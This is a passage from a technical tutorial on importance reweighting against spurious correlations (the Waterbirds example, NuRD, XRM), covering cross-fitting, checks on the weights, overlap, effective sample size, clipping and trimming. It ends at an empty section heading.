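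Stratifying the folds, so that each has the same mix of examples, removes some noise from the weights. A random fold of 200 photographs contains 20 mismatched ones on average, but 12 or 28 would not be unusual. If it contains 28, only 72 of the other 800 are mismatched, so even a perfect learner would estimate a probability of 0.09 and assign a weight of 5.56. If it contains 12, the weight is 4.55. Mismatched photographs therefore get larger weights in the folds that have more of them.

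One can always stratify the folds by the label, or by both the label and the nuisance if the nuisance has a few recorded values. Rodriguez, Lehmann and Diaz-Ordaz (2026), in *DR-Learners for Generalizing CATEs from a Randomized Controlled Trial*, do something similar when they weight clinical trial participants to represent a wider population. They stratify the folds by trial participation, which one of their models predicts.

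If the nuisance has only a few values and every cell is large, cross-fitting is unnecessary, because a table of counts can't overfit to individual photographs. Cross-fitting can do harm when cells are small. For example, suppose a location has 20 photographs and only one shows the unusual bird. When that photograph is in the held-out fold, the other folds contain no such case from that location, so counting gives a probability of zero and an infinite weight. The counts then need smoothing to keep the weight finite.

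### Keeping the held-out labels out of the weight model

Cross-fitting works only if the held-out labels have no influence on the model that supplies the weights. Tuning can easily break this rule. For example, if someone trains on four folds and stops when the loss on the fifth is lowest, they have used the fifth fold's labels to choose that fold's weights. Choosing one stopping time this way probably does little damage, but choosing the best of hundreds of configurations can do more. Validation data should therefore come from the training folds, as in step 3.

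The rule also covers any network that supplies features to the weight model. In the bird experiment, the weight model started from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, which is safe because that network had not seen the labels of these photographs. If someone had first fine-tuned it on the whole training set to predict the type of bird, its features could contain memorised labels, and cross-fitting only the last layer would not remove them. For direct ratio estimation, the shuffled label-nuisance pairs must also come only from the training folds.

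Duplicates are harder to notice. Suppose every photograph appears in the dataset twice. With five random folds, the copy of a held-out photograph is in the training folds about 80% of the time, and a weight model that memorises gives the held-out photograph a weight of 0.5. Even if the remaining 20% get correct weights, the nuisance matches the label in 77% of the weighted data. Ten folds make this worse, because the copy is in the training folds 90% of the time and the match rises to 83%.

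Several X-rays of one patient can cause the same problem if they share a diagnosis and recognisable features at the edge of the image. Assigning all of a patient's images, or all copies of a photograph, to the same fold fixes this.

Repeated backgrounds don't reveal one another's labels if the labels vary. For their bird experiment, Makar and colleagues made 19,000 backgrounds from 500 images by rotating them, zooming in and changing the brightness. Different birds on versions of the same lake help a weight model estimate how often each kind of bird appears there.

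### Combining the folds

Each fold has its own weight model, so the scale of the weights can differ between folds. Suppose four of the five models are correct and the fifth outputs 0.99 where it should output 0.9. The first four folds each have a total weight of 200. The fifth has 1,091, which is 58% of all the weight, and the match in the pooled data is 26%.

Dividing each fold's weights by their average gives every fold the same total and brings the match to 42%. The remaining error is the reversed correlation within the fifth fold, which rescaling cannot change. Restoring the label frequencies with a second weighting doesn't replace this rescaling, because it multiplies all of a label's weights by the same factor in every fold.

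Some differences in scale are due to chance. With correct weights and unstratified folds of 200 photographs, the average weight in a fold typically varies by about 0.08 around one, because the number of mismatched photographs varies. An average of 5 means something is wrong with the weight model, and fixing the model is better than rescaling its weights.

The random split also affects the result. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2026) treats this as an extra source of randomness and illustrates a simple way to gauge it. For reweighting, one can repeat the procedure with several random splits and average each photograph's out-of-fold probabilities before dividing. This is a form of ensembling, and each additional split requires more computation.

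### A single split

A simpler alternative is to train the weight model on one half of the data and use it to weight the other half. This also prevents the model from memorising the labels of the photographs it weights, and using a single model avoids differences in scale. But the predictor can train only on the weighted half. In the running example, that half contains 50 mismatched photographs instead of 100, and reweighting relies on these most. Rodriguez and colleagues choose cross-fitting over a single split for this reason.

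A single split makes more sense when there are extra examples that the predictor can't use. The weight model needs only labels and nuisances. If a hospital has released diagnoses and scanner types for thousands more patients but not their X-rays, the weight model can train on those records and the predictor can train on all the available X-rays. The relation between nuisance and label must be the same in those records as in the training data.

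### Held-out mistakes in XRM

Cross-risk minimisation (XRM), from *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2024), also uses held-out predictions to avoid memorisation, but it aims to find the photographs that contradict the spurious correlation when nobody has recorded the nuisance. Earlier methods such as JTT rely on an ordinary classifier's mistakes on its own training set, so they have to stop training before the classifier memorises the exceptions. On Waterbirds, one such method reached 79% worst-group accuracy with ideal stopping and 68% without it.

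XRM works in four steps:

1. Assign each training example at random to one of two networks. The networks receive whole images and learn to predict the label.
2. During training, compare each example's label with the prediction of the network that did not train on it. If they differ, replace the label with the prediction, with a probability that depends on the network's confidence. For two classes and a predicted probability p, this probability is 2p − 1. A mistake made with 99% confidence changes the label 98% of the time, and one made with 60% confidence changes it 20% of the time.
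3. Choose the settings that leave the most changed labels at the end of training.
4. Mark an example as an exception if either network misclassifies its original label.

The changed labels make both networks rely more on the shortcut, because confident mistakes early in training often come from using it. In the ideal case, the networks classify every matched photograph correctly and every mismatched one incorrectly.

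So XRM deliberately encourages the behaviour that ruins cross-fitted weights. A network that relies entirely on the shortcut gives the labels of mismatched photographs a probability near zero, and dividing by that probability would produce enormous weights. XRM avoids this by using only the predicted class. It uses the mistakes to divide the data into groups, one for each combination of label and exception status, and other methods can then balance the groups by counting the examples in each.

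Pezeshki and colleagues compared these groups with groups based on human annotations. The table gives test accuracy on the worst group, averaged over ten runs. GroupDRO minimises the loss on the worst group, and RWG reweights the groups so that they count equally.

| | Class labels only | Human annotations | XRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, GroupDRO | 67.3% | 86.5% | 88.1% |
| Waterbirds, RWG | 66.8% | 87.3% | 82.0% |
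| Average of seven datasets, GroupDRO | 61.6% | 70.1% | 78.1% |

The higher average for XRM comes entirely from a version of Colored-MNIST, where XRM reached 69.7% and human annotations reached 10.1%. Over the other six datasets, the averages are 79.5% for XRM and 80.1% for human annotations. Matching human annotations is still impressive, and XRM takes about as long as one ordinary training run. But XRM assumes that networks rely more on the nuisance than on the real clue. By the earlier impossibility theorem, no method that uses only images and labels can guarantee this.

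### Double machine learning

Cross-fitting comes from statistics, where estimating one quantity, such as a drug's effect, often depends on other functions, such as each patient's probability of receiving the drug. Statisticians call these nuisance functions. In reweighting, the nuisance function is p(y|z), not the nuisance z itself (such as the background).

Ahrens and colleagues explain two ways that estimating these functions can distort the final result. Regularisation bias is the direct effect of an error in the estimated function. Overfitting bias arises because the function is estimated from the same observations used in the final calculation. Double machine learning uses an orthogonal formula to reduce regularisation bias and cross-fitting to reduce overfitting bias. Jerzy Neyman introduced orthogonal scores in 1959, and statisticians were already splitting samples for similar purposes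 by the late 1970s.

NuRD uses cross-fitting but not an orthogonal formula. *Overlap-Adaptive Regularization for Conditional Average Treatment Effect Estimation* (2025) gives the formal definition. Let L(g, η) be the expected loss of a predictor g when the nuisance function is η, and let g* be the best predictor for the true η. The loss is Neyman-orthogonal if its cross-derivative is zero:

D_η D_g L(g*, η)[g − g*, η̂ − η] = 0

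D_g is how fast the loss changes as the predictor moves away from g*, and D_η is how fast that slope changes as an error enters η. When the cross-derivative is zero, a small error in η leaves the slope at g* at zero to first order, so the best predictor hardly moves.

The weighted loss does not satisfy this condition. Its expected value is E_p[w(y, z) · ℓ(g(x), y)], where ℓ is the loss on one example. Let h(x) be a small change in the prediction, δ(y, z) an error in the weight, and ℓ′ the derivative of ℓ with respect to the prediction. The cross-derivative is then

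E_p[δ(y, z) · ℓ′(g*(x), y) · h(x)]

Because g* is the best predictor for the correct weights, this average is zero when w replaces δ, but it is generally not zero for other functions. For example, if δ is positive for mismatched photographs and negative for matched ones, the loss falls when the predictor starts to treat a background as evidence against the label it usually appears with.

### Testing the fourth-order remark

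Makar and colleagues suggest that these errors hardly matter. Their generalisation bounds assume that the weights are known or perfectly estimated. In an appendix, they justify this assumption by saying that error in the weights has only a "fourth order dependence" in the final classifier, a result they credit to Foster and Syrgkanis's *Orthogonal Statistical Learning* (2019).

Suppose that, in the example of the half-hidden birds, the weight model recognises the background perfectly but gives the usual bird a probability of 0.9 + e instead of 0.9. In the weighted data, the odds that the background matches the bird are then 9(0.1 − e)/(0.9 + e). The best predictor adds the logarithm of these odds, which is about −11e for small e, to the evidence from shape. The table also gives the predictor's extra log loss on data where background and bird are independent.

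| Error e | Log odds given to the background | Extra log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.12 | 0.0013 |
| 0.02 | −0.25 | 0.0056 |
| 0.04 | −0.55 | 0.029 |

Doubling the error roughly doubles the predictor's reliance on the background and multiplies the extra loss by four to five. The predictor therefore changes to first order in the error, while the loss changes to second order because it is flat around the best predictor. If the loss changed only to fourth order, doubling a small error would multiply the extra loss by 16.

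Rodriguez and colleagues compare two ways of estimating how a treatment's effect varies between patients. The first is a weighted regression, in which errors in the weights have a first-order effect on the estimate. The second uses an orthogonal loss, which combines the weights with a model of the outcome. In the bound on the second method's extra loss, errors in the weight models appear only as fourth powers or as squares multiplied by the square of another error. NuRD's weighted loss resembles the weighted regression.

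Makar and colleagues' conclusion probably still holds for their own experiments, where the label and the nuisance each have two values. The error in a probability estimated by counting shrinks like 1/√n, so its square shrinks like 1/n, which is faster than the roughly 1/√n rate of the main term in their bound. The error of a network that estimates p(y|z) from image borders may shrink more slowly. If it shrinks like n^(−1/4), its square shrinks only as fast as the main term and is no longer negligible.

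One could make the weighted loss orthogonal by adding a model m(y, z) of the predictor's average loss for each combination of label and nuisance. The corrected loss would be

E_p[w(y, z) · (ℓ − m(y, z))] + the average of m(y, z) over independent labels and nuisances

If m is correct, ℓ − m averages to zero for every combination, so an error in w has no effect. But m is hard to estimate because the predictor's losses change throughout training and the second average includes combinations that almost never occur in the data. For image borders, estimating m could be as hard as estimating the weights.

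### Evidence that cross-fitting helps

Puli and colleagues report four sets of extra experiments with reweighting-NuRD. They varied the relation between nuisance and label in the test data, the width of the border, and the strength of the independence penalty, and also ran the method without a nuisance. They didn't turn cross-fitting off in any of these experiments, so the paper doesn't show how much of NuRD's advantage over ERM depends on it.

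The closest evidence comes from estimating treatment effects. In the simulations by Karim and Fu described earlier, random forests gave far better interval coverage when they made predictions only for people outside their training data.

Weckstein, Dahabreh and colleagues (2026), in *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?*, ran each of their models with and without cross-fitting. They focused mainly on TabPFN, a network for tabular data that is pretrained on millions of synthetic datasets. It takes the labeled examples from a new dataset as input and makes its predictions in a single pass, without changing its parameters. It can still overfit by copying the label of an example that is both in its input and among the cases to predict.

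In one set of simulations, the treatment and the outcome depended on four variables in a simple way. With 200 people and no cross-fitting, TabPFN's nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 66% of the time. Coverage was 87% to 88% for ensembles that included simple regression models. With cross-fitting, TabPFN's coverage averaged 95% to 96% over samples of 200, 1,200 and 5,000 people. Weckstein and colleagues attribute the poor coverage to overfitted treatment probabilities, which showed a pattern consistent with memorised treatment labels.

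Cross-fitting mattered less with more data. In a harder version of the simulation with 5,000 people, TabPFN's bias was below 2% with or without cross-fitting. But coverage without cross-fitting was also poor in simulations based on real medical records, which had 1,000 mother-child pairs and many more variables. Image borders are closer to the medical-records case, since each border has far more colour values than there are training photographs.

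These studies measured the coverage of confidence intervals, not the accuracy of classifiers on shifted data. Their estimators used a model of the outcome, which partly protects them against bad weights. A classifier trained on a weighted loss lacks this protection, so memorisation could harm it more.

Cross-fitting also can't make up for a poor choice of model. Ahrens and colleagues re-analysed an online labour market study that used the text of job advertisements as control variables. Even with double machine learning, the estimates varied substantially between reasonable learning algorithms, sometimes enough to change the conclusion.

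A simple, direct test on images would be to run reweighting twice with the same weight network, once with cross-fitting and once without, on photographs whose backgrounds are recorded but hidden from the network. Comparing how often background and label match in the two weighted datasets would show how much cross-fitting changed the weights. Testing the resulting predictors at both a 90% and a 10% match would show whether either run had undercorrected or overcorrected.

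## Checking the weights and the overlap they need

Anyone who has estimated weights can run three checks on them before training a predictor. The checks use only the labels, the nuisances and the raw weights. Rescaling the weights or restoring the label frequencies before running the checks would hide some faults.

### The average weight

With correct weights, the average over the training distribution is

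E_p[w] = Σ p(y, z) · p(y)/p(y|z) = Σ p(y) · p(z) = 1

The middle step uses p(y, z) = p(y|z) · p(z), and the sum runs over every pair of label and nuisance value. The same cancellation shows that the weights average to one within each label and within each nuisance value. The table gives the average weight for the 1,000 bird photographs under the correct weights and four faulty sets of weights.

| Weights | Matched, mismatched | Average weight | Match in the weighted data |
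|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.556, 5 | 1.00 | 50% |
| Fully memorised | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 90% |
| Partly memorised | 0.526, 1.25 | 0.60 | 79% |
| Out-of-fold, overconfident | 0.505, 50 | 5.45 | 8% |
| Weight model ignores the background | 1, 1 | 1.00 | 90% |

The average exposes memorisation and overconfidence, but it misses a weight model that has learned nothing. The algebra explains why. Suppose both labels are equally common and the weight model gives probability s to a label whose true probability is π. On new photographs, the average weight at that nuisance value is

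½ · [π/s + (1 − π)/(1 − s)] = 1 + (2s − 1)(s − π) / [2s(1 − s)]

This average equals one when s = π, but also when s = 0.5. For π = 0.9, it rises above one when the model is overconfident and falls below one when the model is underconfident. Underconfidence can't lower it past 0.8, its value at s = 0.75, so an average of 0.5 or 0.6 suggests memorisation or missing combinations of label and nuisance.

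An overall average can also hide errors that cancel. If the weight model gives the usual bird a probability of 0.93 on water and 0.75 on land, the weights average 1.2 on water, 0.8 on land and 1.00 overall. Averaging the weights separately for each background reveals the errors.

Small deviations of the average weight from one are weak evidence of a problem, because the average of the correct weights typically varies by about 0.04 in random samples of 1,000 photographs. If the weights come from counting and every cell has at least one photograph, the average is exactly one by construction and so carries no information.

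In an example from the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the estimated treatment effect depends heavily on how the weights are scaled. Dividing the weighted sums by the number of people in the sample gives −1.516 (standard error 0.496), while dividing by the sums of the weights gives −0.156 (standard error 0.258). The two estimates can differ only if the weights in at least one treatment group don't add up to the number of people in the sample.

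### The weighted table of label against nuisance

The next check is to add up the weights in each cell. In balanced data, a cell's weighted count equals its row total times its column total, divided by the overall total. For the birds, every cell should have 250. The model that ignores the background fails this check, with 450 in the matched cells and 50 in the others.

A balanced table shows only that the weights work for the categories in the table. Suppose the weights come from counting water and land backgrounds, and half of the water backgrounds show the sea and half show lakes. A balanced table of water and land doesn't show whether the sea and lakes are each balanced across the labels.

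| Background | Waterbirds | Landbirds | Weighted waterbirds | Weighted landbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea | 245 | 5 | 136 | 25 |
| Lake | 205 | 45 | 114 | 225 |
| Land | 50 | 450 | 250 | 250 |

Sea and lake backgrounds together have 250 waterbirds and 250 landbirds, so the two-by-two table is perfectly balanced. But 84% of the birds on sea backgrounds are still waterbirds, and 66% of those on lake backgrounds are now landbirds.

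Image borders have no natural categories, but one can compare averages instead. For any function h of the nuisance, the weighted average of h should be the same for both labels, because

E_p[w · h(z) | y] = Σ p(z|y) · h(z) · p(y)/p(y|z) = Σ p(z) · h(z)

*A First Course in Causal Inference* uses the same identity to check weights in medical and social studies. It treats each covariate as if it were an outcome. The treatment cannot have affected the covariate, so an estimated effect clearly different from zero means the weights have failed to balance it. In the book's example, all but one of the covariates passed. For borders, h could be the average brightness or the amount of blue, but the check covers only the functions that someone thinks to try.

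### A new classifier

A classifier can search for the remaining differences automatically. It is trained to predict the label from the nuisance on part of the weighted data, then tested on the rest, also with the weights. If the weights are correct, the label is independent of the nuisance in the weighted data, so with two equally common labels, any classifier's expected accuracy is at most 50% and its expected log loss is at least 0.693.

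The check requires a new classifier. With the overconfident weights in the first table, a new classifier learns the reversed relation between the nuisance and the label and scores 92%, which shows that the weights are wrong.

This check can miss a dependence that the classifier is too weak to find, and a classifier with the same design as the weight model may miss the same patterns. Running the classifier on the unweighted data first helps show whether it can detect the dependence. If it scores 90% there and 50% after weighting, the drop is evidence that the weights removed dependence that it could detect. If it scores 50% both times, it failed to recognise the background.

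Noise also limits the check. Of 200 held-out photographs, about 20 are mismatched, and these carry half the weight. The standard error of the weighted accuracy is then about 6 percentage points, so a 60% match could easily pass as balanced.

Makar and colleagues apply a related test when choosing between predictors. On each validation fold, they measure the weighted distance between a predictor's internal representations of images with one nuisance value and images with the other. They discard any predictor whose distance differs significantly from zero at the 5% level, then choose the most accurate of the rest. They use held-out folds because the distance measured on a predictor's training data can be smaller than the true distance. As with the classifier, failing to detect a dependence in a small sample is weak evidence that none exists.

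None of these checks can detect a factor that z leaves out.

### Combinations that never occur

The derivation of the weights assumes overlap, meaning that every label can occur with every nuisance value. Without overlap, reweighting fails even if the weights are estimated perfectly. Makar and colleagues write the condition as P(V)P(Y) ≪ P(V, Y), where V is the nuisance, Y is the label, and ≪ means that the right side is positive wherever the left side is.

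Suppose the photographs include no waterbirds on land, and all 500 waterbirds are on water.

| Cell | Photographs | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 500 | 0.55 | 275 |
| Waterbird on land | 0 | none | 0 |
| Landbird on water | 50 | 5.5 | 275 |
| Landbird on land | 450 | 0.5 | 225 |

After reweighting, landbirds and waterbirds are balanced on water backgrounds, but every bird on land is still a landbird. No choice of weights can change this, because the data contain no waterbirds on land. The average weight is 0.775, which is 0.225 below one. This gap is the share that waterbirds on land would have under independence (0.5 × 0.45). In general, the average weight falls below one by the total probability that independence would give to the missing pairs of label and nuisance.

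Restoring the label frequencies does not help. It gives the waterbirds a total weight of 500, all on water backgrounds, where the landbirds have only 275. Waterbirds then make up 65% of the weight on water backgrounds, which brings back part of the spurious correlation among the photographs that had been balanced.

A combination can also be missing by chance. If the background matches the bird 99.9% of the time, a set of 1,000 photographs has one mismatch on average, and 37% of sets have none. The correct weight for a mismatched photograph is 500. The average weight is therefore about 0.5 in a set with no mismatches, 1 in a set with one and 1.5 in a set with two, even though every weight is correct.

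### How many photographs the weighted data are worth

Overlap can hold and still be too weak to be useful. Suppose the losses on individual photographs are independent and have the same variance σ². The variance of their weighted average, (sum of w · loss)/(sum of w), is then

σ² · (sum of w²) / (sum of w)²

A plain average of m photographs has variance σ²/m. The weighted average is therefore as precise as a plain average of (sum of w)²/(sum of w²) photographs, which is the effective sample size.

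For balanced labels and a background that matches each label with probability ρ, the calculation takes three steps:

1. A share ρ of the photographs have weight 1/(2ρ), and a share 1 − ρ have weight 1/(2(1 − ρ)). The average weight is ½ + ½ = 1.
2. The average squared weight is ρ/(4ρ²) + (1 − ρ)/(4(1 − ρ)²) = 1/(4ρ) + 1/(4(1 − ρ)) = 1/(4ρ(1 − ρ)).
3. The effective sample size is n times the squared average weight, divided by the average squared weight, which is 4ρ(1 − ρ)n.

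| Match in training | Mismatched, of 1,000 | Weight of each | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 75% | 250 | 2 | 750 |
| 90% | 100 | 5 | 360 |
| 95% | 50 | 10 | 190 |
| 99% | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 500 | 4 |

When the match is close to 100%, the effective sample size is about four times the number of mismatched photographs. Reaching an effective sample size of 360 takes 1,000 photographs with a 90% match and about 9,100 with a 99% match.

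The same quantity appears in the regression example of Holstege and colleagues. Noise in the fitted coefficients adds σ²(d + 1)/n times the average squared weight to the expected loss, which equals σ²(d + 1) divided by the effective sample size. With 99 features, 1,000 examples and a group weighted up from 10% to 50% of the data, this term is 0.28σ², compared with 0.10σ² without weights.

Bad weights can have a large effective sample size. It is 1,000 for the fully memorised weights, 360 for the correct ones and 119 for the overconfident ones. With a 99.9% match and no mismatched photographs in the sample, all the weights are equal and the effective sample size is again 1,000, its maximum. It should therefore be read together with the average weight, which is 0.5 in that case.

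### The second moment and the learning bound

The average squared weight, or second moment, measures how far the target is from the training data. The chi-squared divergence between them is the average of (q/p − 1)² under p. Since q/p is the weight and the weights average one,

χ²(q‖p) = E_p[w²] − 1

The χ² divergence is the variance of the weights, so the effective sample size is about n/(1 + χ²). The divergence is 1.8 when the nuisance z matches the label in 90% of examples, and 24 when it matches in 99%. It depends on the complexity of z but not on the number of pixels in x.

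Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, show how this quantity limits learning. Let d₂ be the second moment, M the largest weight and n the number of examples, and let the loss lie between 0 and 1. For a single predictor chosen in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ,

target loss ≤ weighted sample loss + 2M · log(1/δ)/(3n) + √(2 · d₂ · log(1/δ)/n)

The proof applies Bernstein's inequality, which bounds an average using the variance and the largest possible value of its terms. If the predictor is chosen from N candidates, log(1/δ) becomes log N + log(1/δ). The n/d₂ in the square root is the effective sample size.

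For 1,000 photographs and δ = 0.05, the two added terms come to 0.08 without weights, 0.14 with a 90% match and 0.49 with a 99% match. If the loss is the error rate, a predictor with a weighted error of 10% on held-out photographs could have a target error of up to 24% with a 90% match and 59% with a 99% match. The bound is conservative, but the possible gap between weighted and target loss does grow with d₂. Cortes and colleagues also prove a lower bound: under mild conditions, there is at least a fixed small probability that some predictor's weighted loss differs from its target loss by √((d₂ − 1)/(4n)) or more. This is 0.02 for a 90% match and 0.08 for a 99% match.

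The weights can be unbounded. In one of the simulations by Puli and colleagues, the nuisance is normally distributed with mean 0.5 for one label and −0.5 for the other, and variance 1 for both. In the tails, one label becomes arbitrarily unlikely, so its weight can be arbitrarily large. But the second moment of the weights is only (3 + e)/4 = 1.43, so the 10,000 training examples have an effective sample size of about 7,000. For unbounded weights, Cortes and colleagues prove that weighted learning still works if the second moment is finite, but their bound on the error shrinks like n^(−3/8) instead of n^(−1/2).

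### Why rich nuisances strain overlap

The conflict between a detailed z and good overlap also arises in causal inference, with the treatment as the label and the patient's covariates as the nuisance. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) examines strict overlap, which requires every p(y|z) to lie between η and 1 − η for some fixed η above zero. For balanced labels, this caps the weights at 0.5/η.

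Strict overlap constrains every nuisance value, so it also limits how different the two labels' nuisances can be overall. In particular, no classifier can predict y from z with accuracy above 1 − η, which gives a practical test. If a classifier predicts the label from held-out borders with 97% accuracy, η can be at most about 0.03, so some weights must be at least about 17. Low accuracy doesn't guarantee overlap, however, because z may still determine the label for a few photographs.

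The limits tighten as features accumulate. For p features and balanced labels, D'Amour and colleagues prove that the average difference between the two labels' feature means is at most

√(1/(η(1 − η)) − 4) · √(λ/p)

where λ is the largest variance of the features along any direction, taken within one label. With η = 0.1, the first factor is 2.67. If the features are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the average difference can be at most 0.84 standard deviations with 10 features, 0.27 with 100 and 0.014 with 35,280, the number of colour values in a bird photograph's border. Strict overlap would then require the borders of waterbird and landbird photographs to be almost identical on average.

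Weak cues can add up to a serious problem. Suppose a border contains k cues that are independent given the label, and each cue matches the label 60% of the time. If the two labels are equally common, the average squared weight at a given border is ¼ · (2 + odds + 1/odds), where "odds" means the odds of one label against the other given that border. Averaging over borders gives ¼ · (3 + (7/6)^k).

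| Number of cues | Best accuracy from the cues | Largest weight | Effective sample size, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1.25 | 960 |
| 10 | 73% | 29 | 521 |
| 20 | 81% | 1,663 | 161 |
| 50 | 92% | 319 million | 1.8 |

Fifty weak cues together predict the label about as well as the water or land background does, but reweighting for them leaves an effective sample size of about 1.8, compared with 360 for the background. The background never predicts the label with more than 90% certainty, whereas the cues together sometimes make the label almost certain, and the rare examples that contradict them need enormous weights. A real sample of 1,000 would probably contain none of the most extreme of these examples, so its measured effective sample size would be much higher than 1.8.

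Real borders are less of a problem if their pixels are strongly correlated. When a few common factors, such as overall brightness, account for most of the variation, λ grows in proportion to p and the limit on the means stops shrinking. D'Amour and colleagues also show that overlap in a summary of z is enough if the summary contains all the information z has about the label. If a border predicts the type of bird only by revealing water or land, p(y|z) is a weighted average of 0.9 and 0.1, so it stays between those values however many pixels the border has.

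In Waterbirds, where the birds were pasted onto backgrounds, one two-valued summary of the background probably captures nearly all of its information about the label. When Puli and colleagues widened the border from 23% to 44% of the image, NuRD's accuracy on the reversed test set hardly changed (83% and 81%). In ordinary photographs, the type of beach, the season and the photographer's habits may each add information about the species, so we can't assume that one two-valued summary captures it all.

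### Clipping large weights

A common response to large weights is to cap them at some value c. Clipping replaces the nuisance-randomised distribution with one proportional to

min(w, c) · p(x, y, z)

In the bird example, capping the weights gives another member of the nuisance-varying family, with a matched share between 50% and 90%. A cap of 3 leaves the total weight of the matched photographs at 500 and lowers that of the mismatched ones from 500 to 300. The matched share is then 500/800 = 63%, and the effective sample size rises from 360 to 800²/(278 + 900) = 543.

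The next table shows how this affects the half-hidden birds, whose shape gives odds of 3 to 1. The last two columns describe the best predictor for each weighted distribution, tested on data where the background matches the bird 10% of the time.

| Cap | Match in the weighted data | Effective sample size | Accuracy at 10% match | Log loss at 10% match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 360 | 75% | 0.56 |
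| 3 | 63% | 543 | 75% | 0.74 |
| 2 | 71% | 723 | 75% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 83% | 953 | 10% | 1.30 |

Accuracy does not change until the cap falls below 1.67, where the predictor starts to follow the background because its odds exceed 3 to 1. Log loss worsens at much higher caps, and with a cap of 3 it is already above the 0.69 that comes from ignoring the picture. The table assumes unlimited data, so it shows the harm from clipping but not the benefit of less noisy training.

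Clipping works better when the large weights are mistakes. If the overconfident weight model gives mismatched photographs a weight of 50, a cap of 5 brings the match from 8% to 48%, which is almost correct. Cortes and colleagues draw the same distinction. In their simulated task, where they knew the true weights, clipping made no difference until it affected the largest 1% of weights, and then it only hurt performance.

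Choosing the cap is difficult because the result can depend on it. In the treatment example from *A First Course in Causal Inference*, forcing the probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95 barely changed the estimate of −1.516, but forcing them between 0.1 and 0.9 changed it to −0.713. Reporting results for several caps at least shows whether the conclusion depends on the cap.

Cortes and colleagues suggest a smoother alternative: sort the weights into equally sized groups and replace each weight with its group's average. This is ordinary importance weighting when each group has one example, and ordinary training when there is only one group. They chose the number of groups by cross-validation, and in their simulated task the error fell faster with sample size than it did with the original weights. Averaging within groups keeps the overall average weight at one but changes the target. If the bird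 photographs are split into five groups of 200, the 100 mismatched photographs share a group with 100 matched ones. All 200 then get a weight of 2.78, and matched photographs carry 72% of the total weight.

### Trimming photographs without overlap

Trimming drops every photograph whose nuisance value makes one of the labels too unlikely. In the example with no waterbirds on land, it removes all 450 land photographs and balances the 550 that remain. The target is then the nuisance-randomised distribution for water backgrounds only, p(y) · p(z | z is kept) · p(x|y, z). The weighted data can show how well a predictor works on water, but not on land. Using the predictor on land assumes that the features that distinguish the birds on water also distinguish them on land.

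The rule has to depend on the nuisance value and apply to both labels. Dropping the photographs with the largest weights instead can strengthen the dependence between the nuisance and the label. In the original example, dropping every photograph with a weight above 3 would remove all 100 mismatched photographs and leave only matched ones.

Trimming can also discard most of the data. D'Amour and colleagues prove that if we keep only nuisance values for which both labels have a probability of at least t, the share kept is at most (1 − a)/t, where a is the best possible accuracy of predicting y from z. With t = 0.1, this is at most 30% of the photographs if borders predict the bird with 97% accuracy, and at most 10% if the accuracy is 99%.

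### Using a coarser nuisance

Another option is to replace z with a summary b(z) that has fewer values. The target becomes p(y) · p(b) · p(x|y, b), where the label is independent of the summary but may still depend on details the summary leaves out. In the earlier example with the sea and lakes, grouping both as water gives an effective sample size of 360, but the sea still predicts waterbirds. Using all three backgrounds removes that relation but reduces the effective sample size to 200, because the five landbirds at sea each need a weight of 25.

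Merging categories can also hide a missing combination without solving the problem. If waterbirds occur on forest floors but never on grass, merging forest floor and grass into "land" gives finite weights, but every bird on grass in the reweighted data is still a landbird.

The ideal summary is p(y|z). Once its value is known, z provides no more information about the label, so balancing the label against it removes the whole dependence. Puli and colleagues suggest grouping examples by such a summary as a direction for future work. Grouping would also allow drawing equal numbers from each group instead of weighting, which is impossible when every border is its own group. But p(y|z) predicts the label as well as z does, so it cannot improve overlap. A summary can improve overlap only if it predicts the label less well than z, and balancing against it then leaves some of the dependence in the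 data.

### Averaging several sets of weights

Sometimes the instability comes from the weight estimation itself. In Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction*, the remedy resembles ensembling, but it averages the weights from the different runs instead of the probabilities. Their weights have a different purpose, which is to make all the input features independent of one another, but the reasoning carries over. They split the expected squared error of the averaged weights into three parts:

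- The squared bias, which is the error that remains on average over all runs. Averaging does not change it.
- The variance of a single run divided by the number of runs, K.
- The covariance between the errors of different runs, multiplied by (K − 1)/K. Averaging helps less when the runs make similar mistakes.

The averaged weights target the average of the distributions that the separate sets target. If every set gives each cell of the bird table the correct total of 250, their average does too. For p(y)/p(y|z), averaging the probabilities before dividing is still better.

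Averaging is the only one of these responses to large weights that doesn't deliberately change the target, but it cannot make up for poor overlap. When the nuisance matches the label in 99% of photographs, even a perfect average of many runs gives each mismatched photograph a weight of 50, and 1,000 photographs still have an effective sample size of about 40.

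## Training the predictor on the weighted data

The predictor takes the whole photograph as input and never receives the nuisance. Puli and colleagues mention two ways to use the weights in training. One is to multiply each photograph's loss by its weight. The other is to keep the loss unweighted and fill each training batch by drawing photographs with replacement, with probability proportional to their weights.

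### Weighting the loss or sampling by weight

Weighting the loss and sampling by weight push the predictor in the same direction on average, but with sampling by weight the gradient varies less from batch to batch. In the running example, a batch of 20 photographs drawn uniformly contains two mismatched ones on average, and 12% of such batches contain none. A batch of 20 drawn by weight contains ten on average. If the gradients of individual photographs average zero and have the same variance, the variance of a batch's gradient is 2.78 times as large with a weighted loss as with sampling by weight, because the average squared weight is 2.78. A batch with a weighted loss then needs about 56 photographs to be as stable as a batch of 20 drawn by weight.

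However, sampling adds no information. In 1,000 draws, each mismatched photograph comes up five times on average, while 57% of the matched ones don't come up. The effective sample size of the dataset is still 360.

Using both methods at once is a mistake because it squares the weights. Each matched photograph would count 0.31 and each mismatched one 25, so the background would match the bird in only 10% of the weighted data.

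### Choosing a model on weighted held-out data

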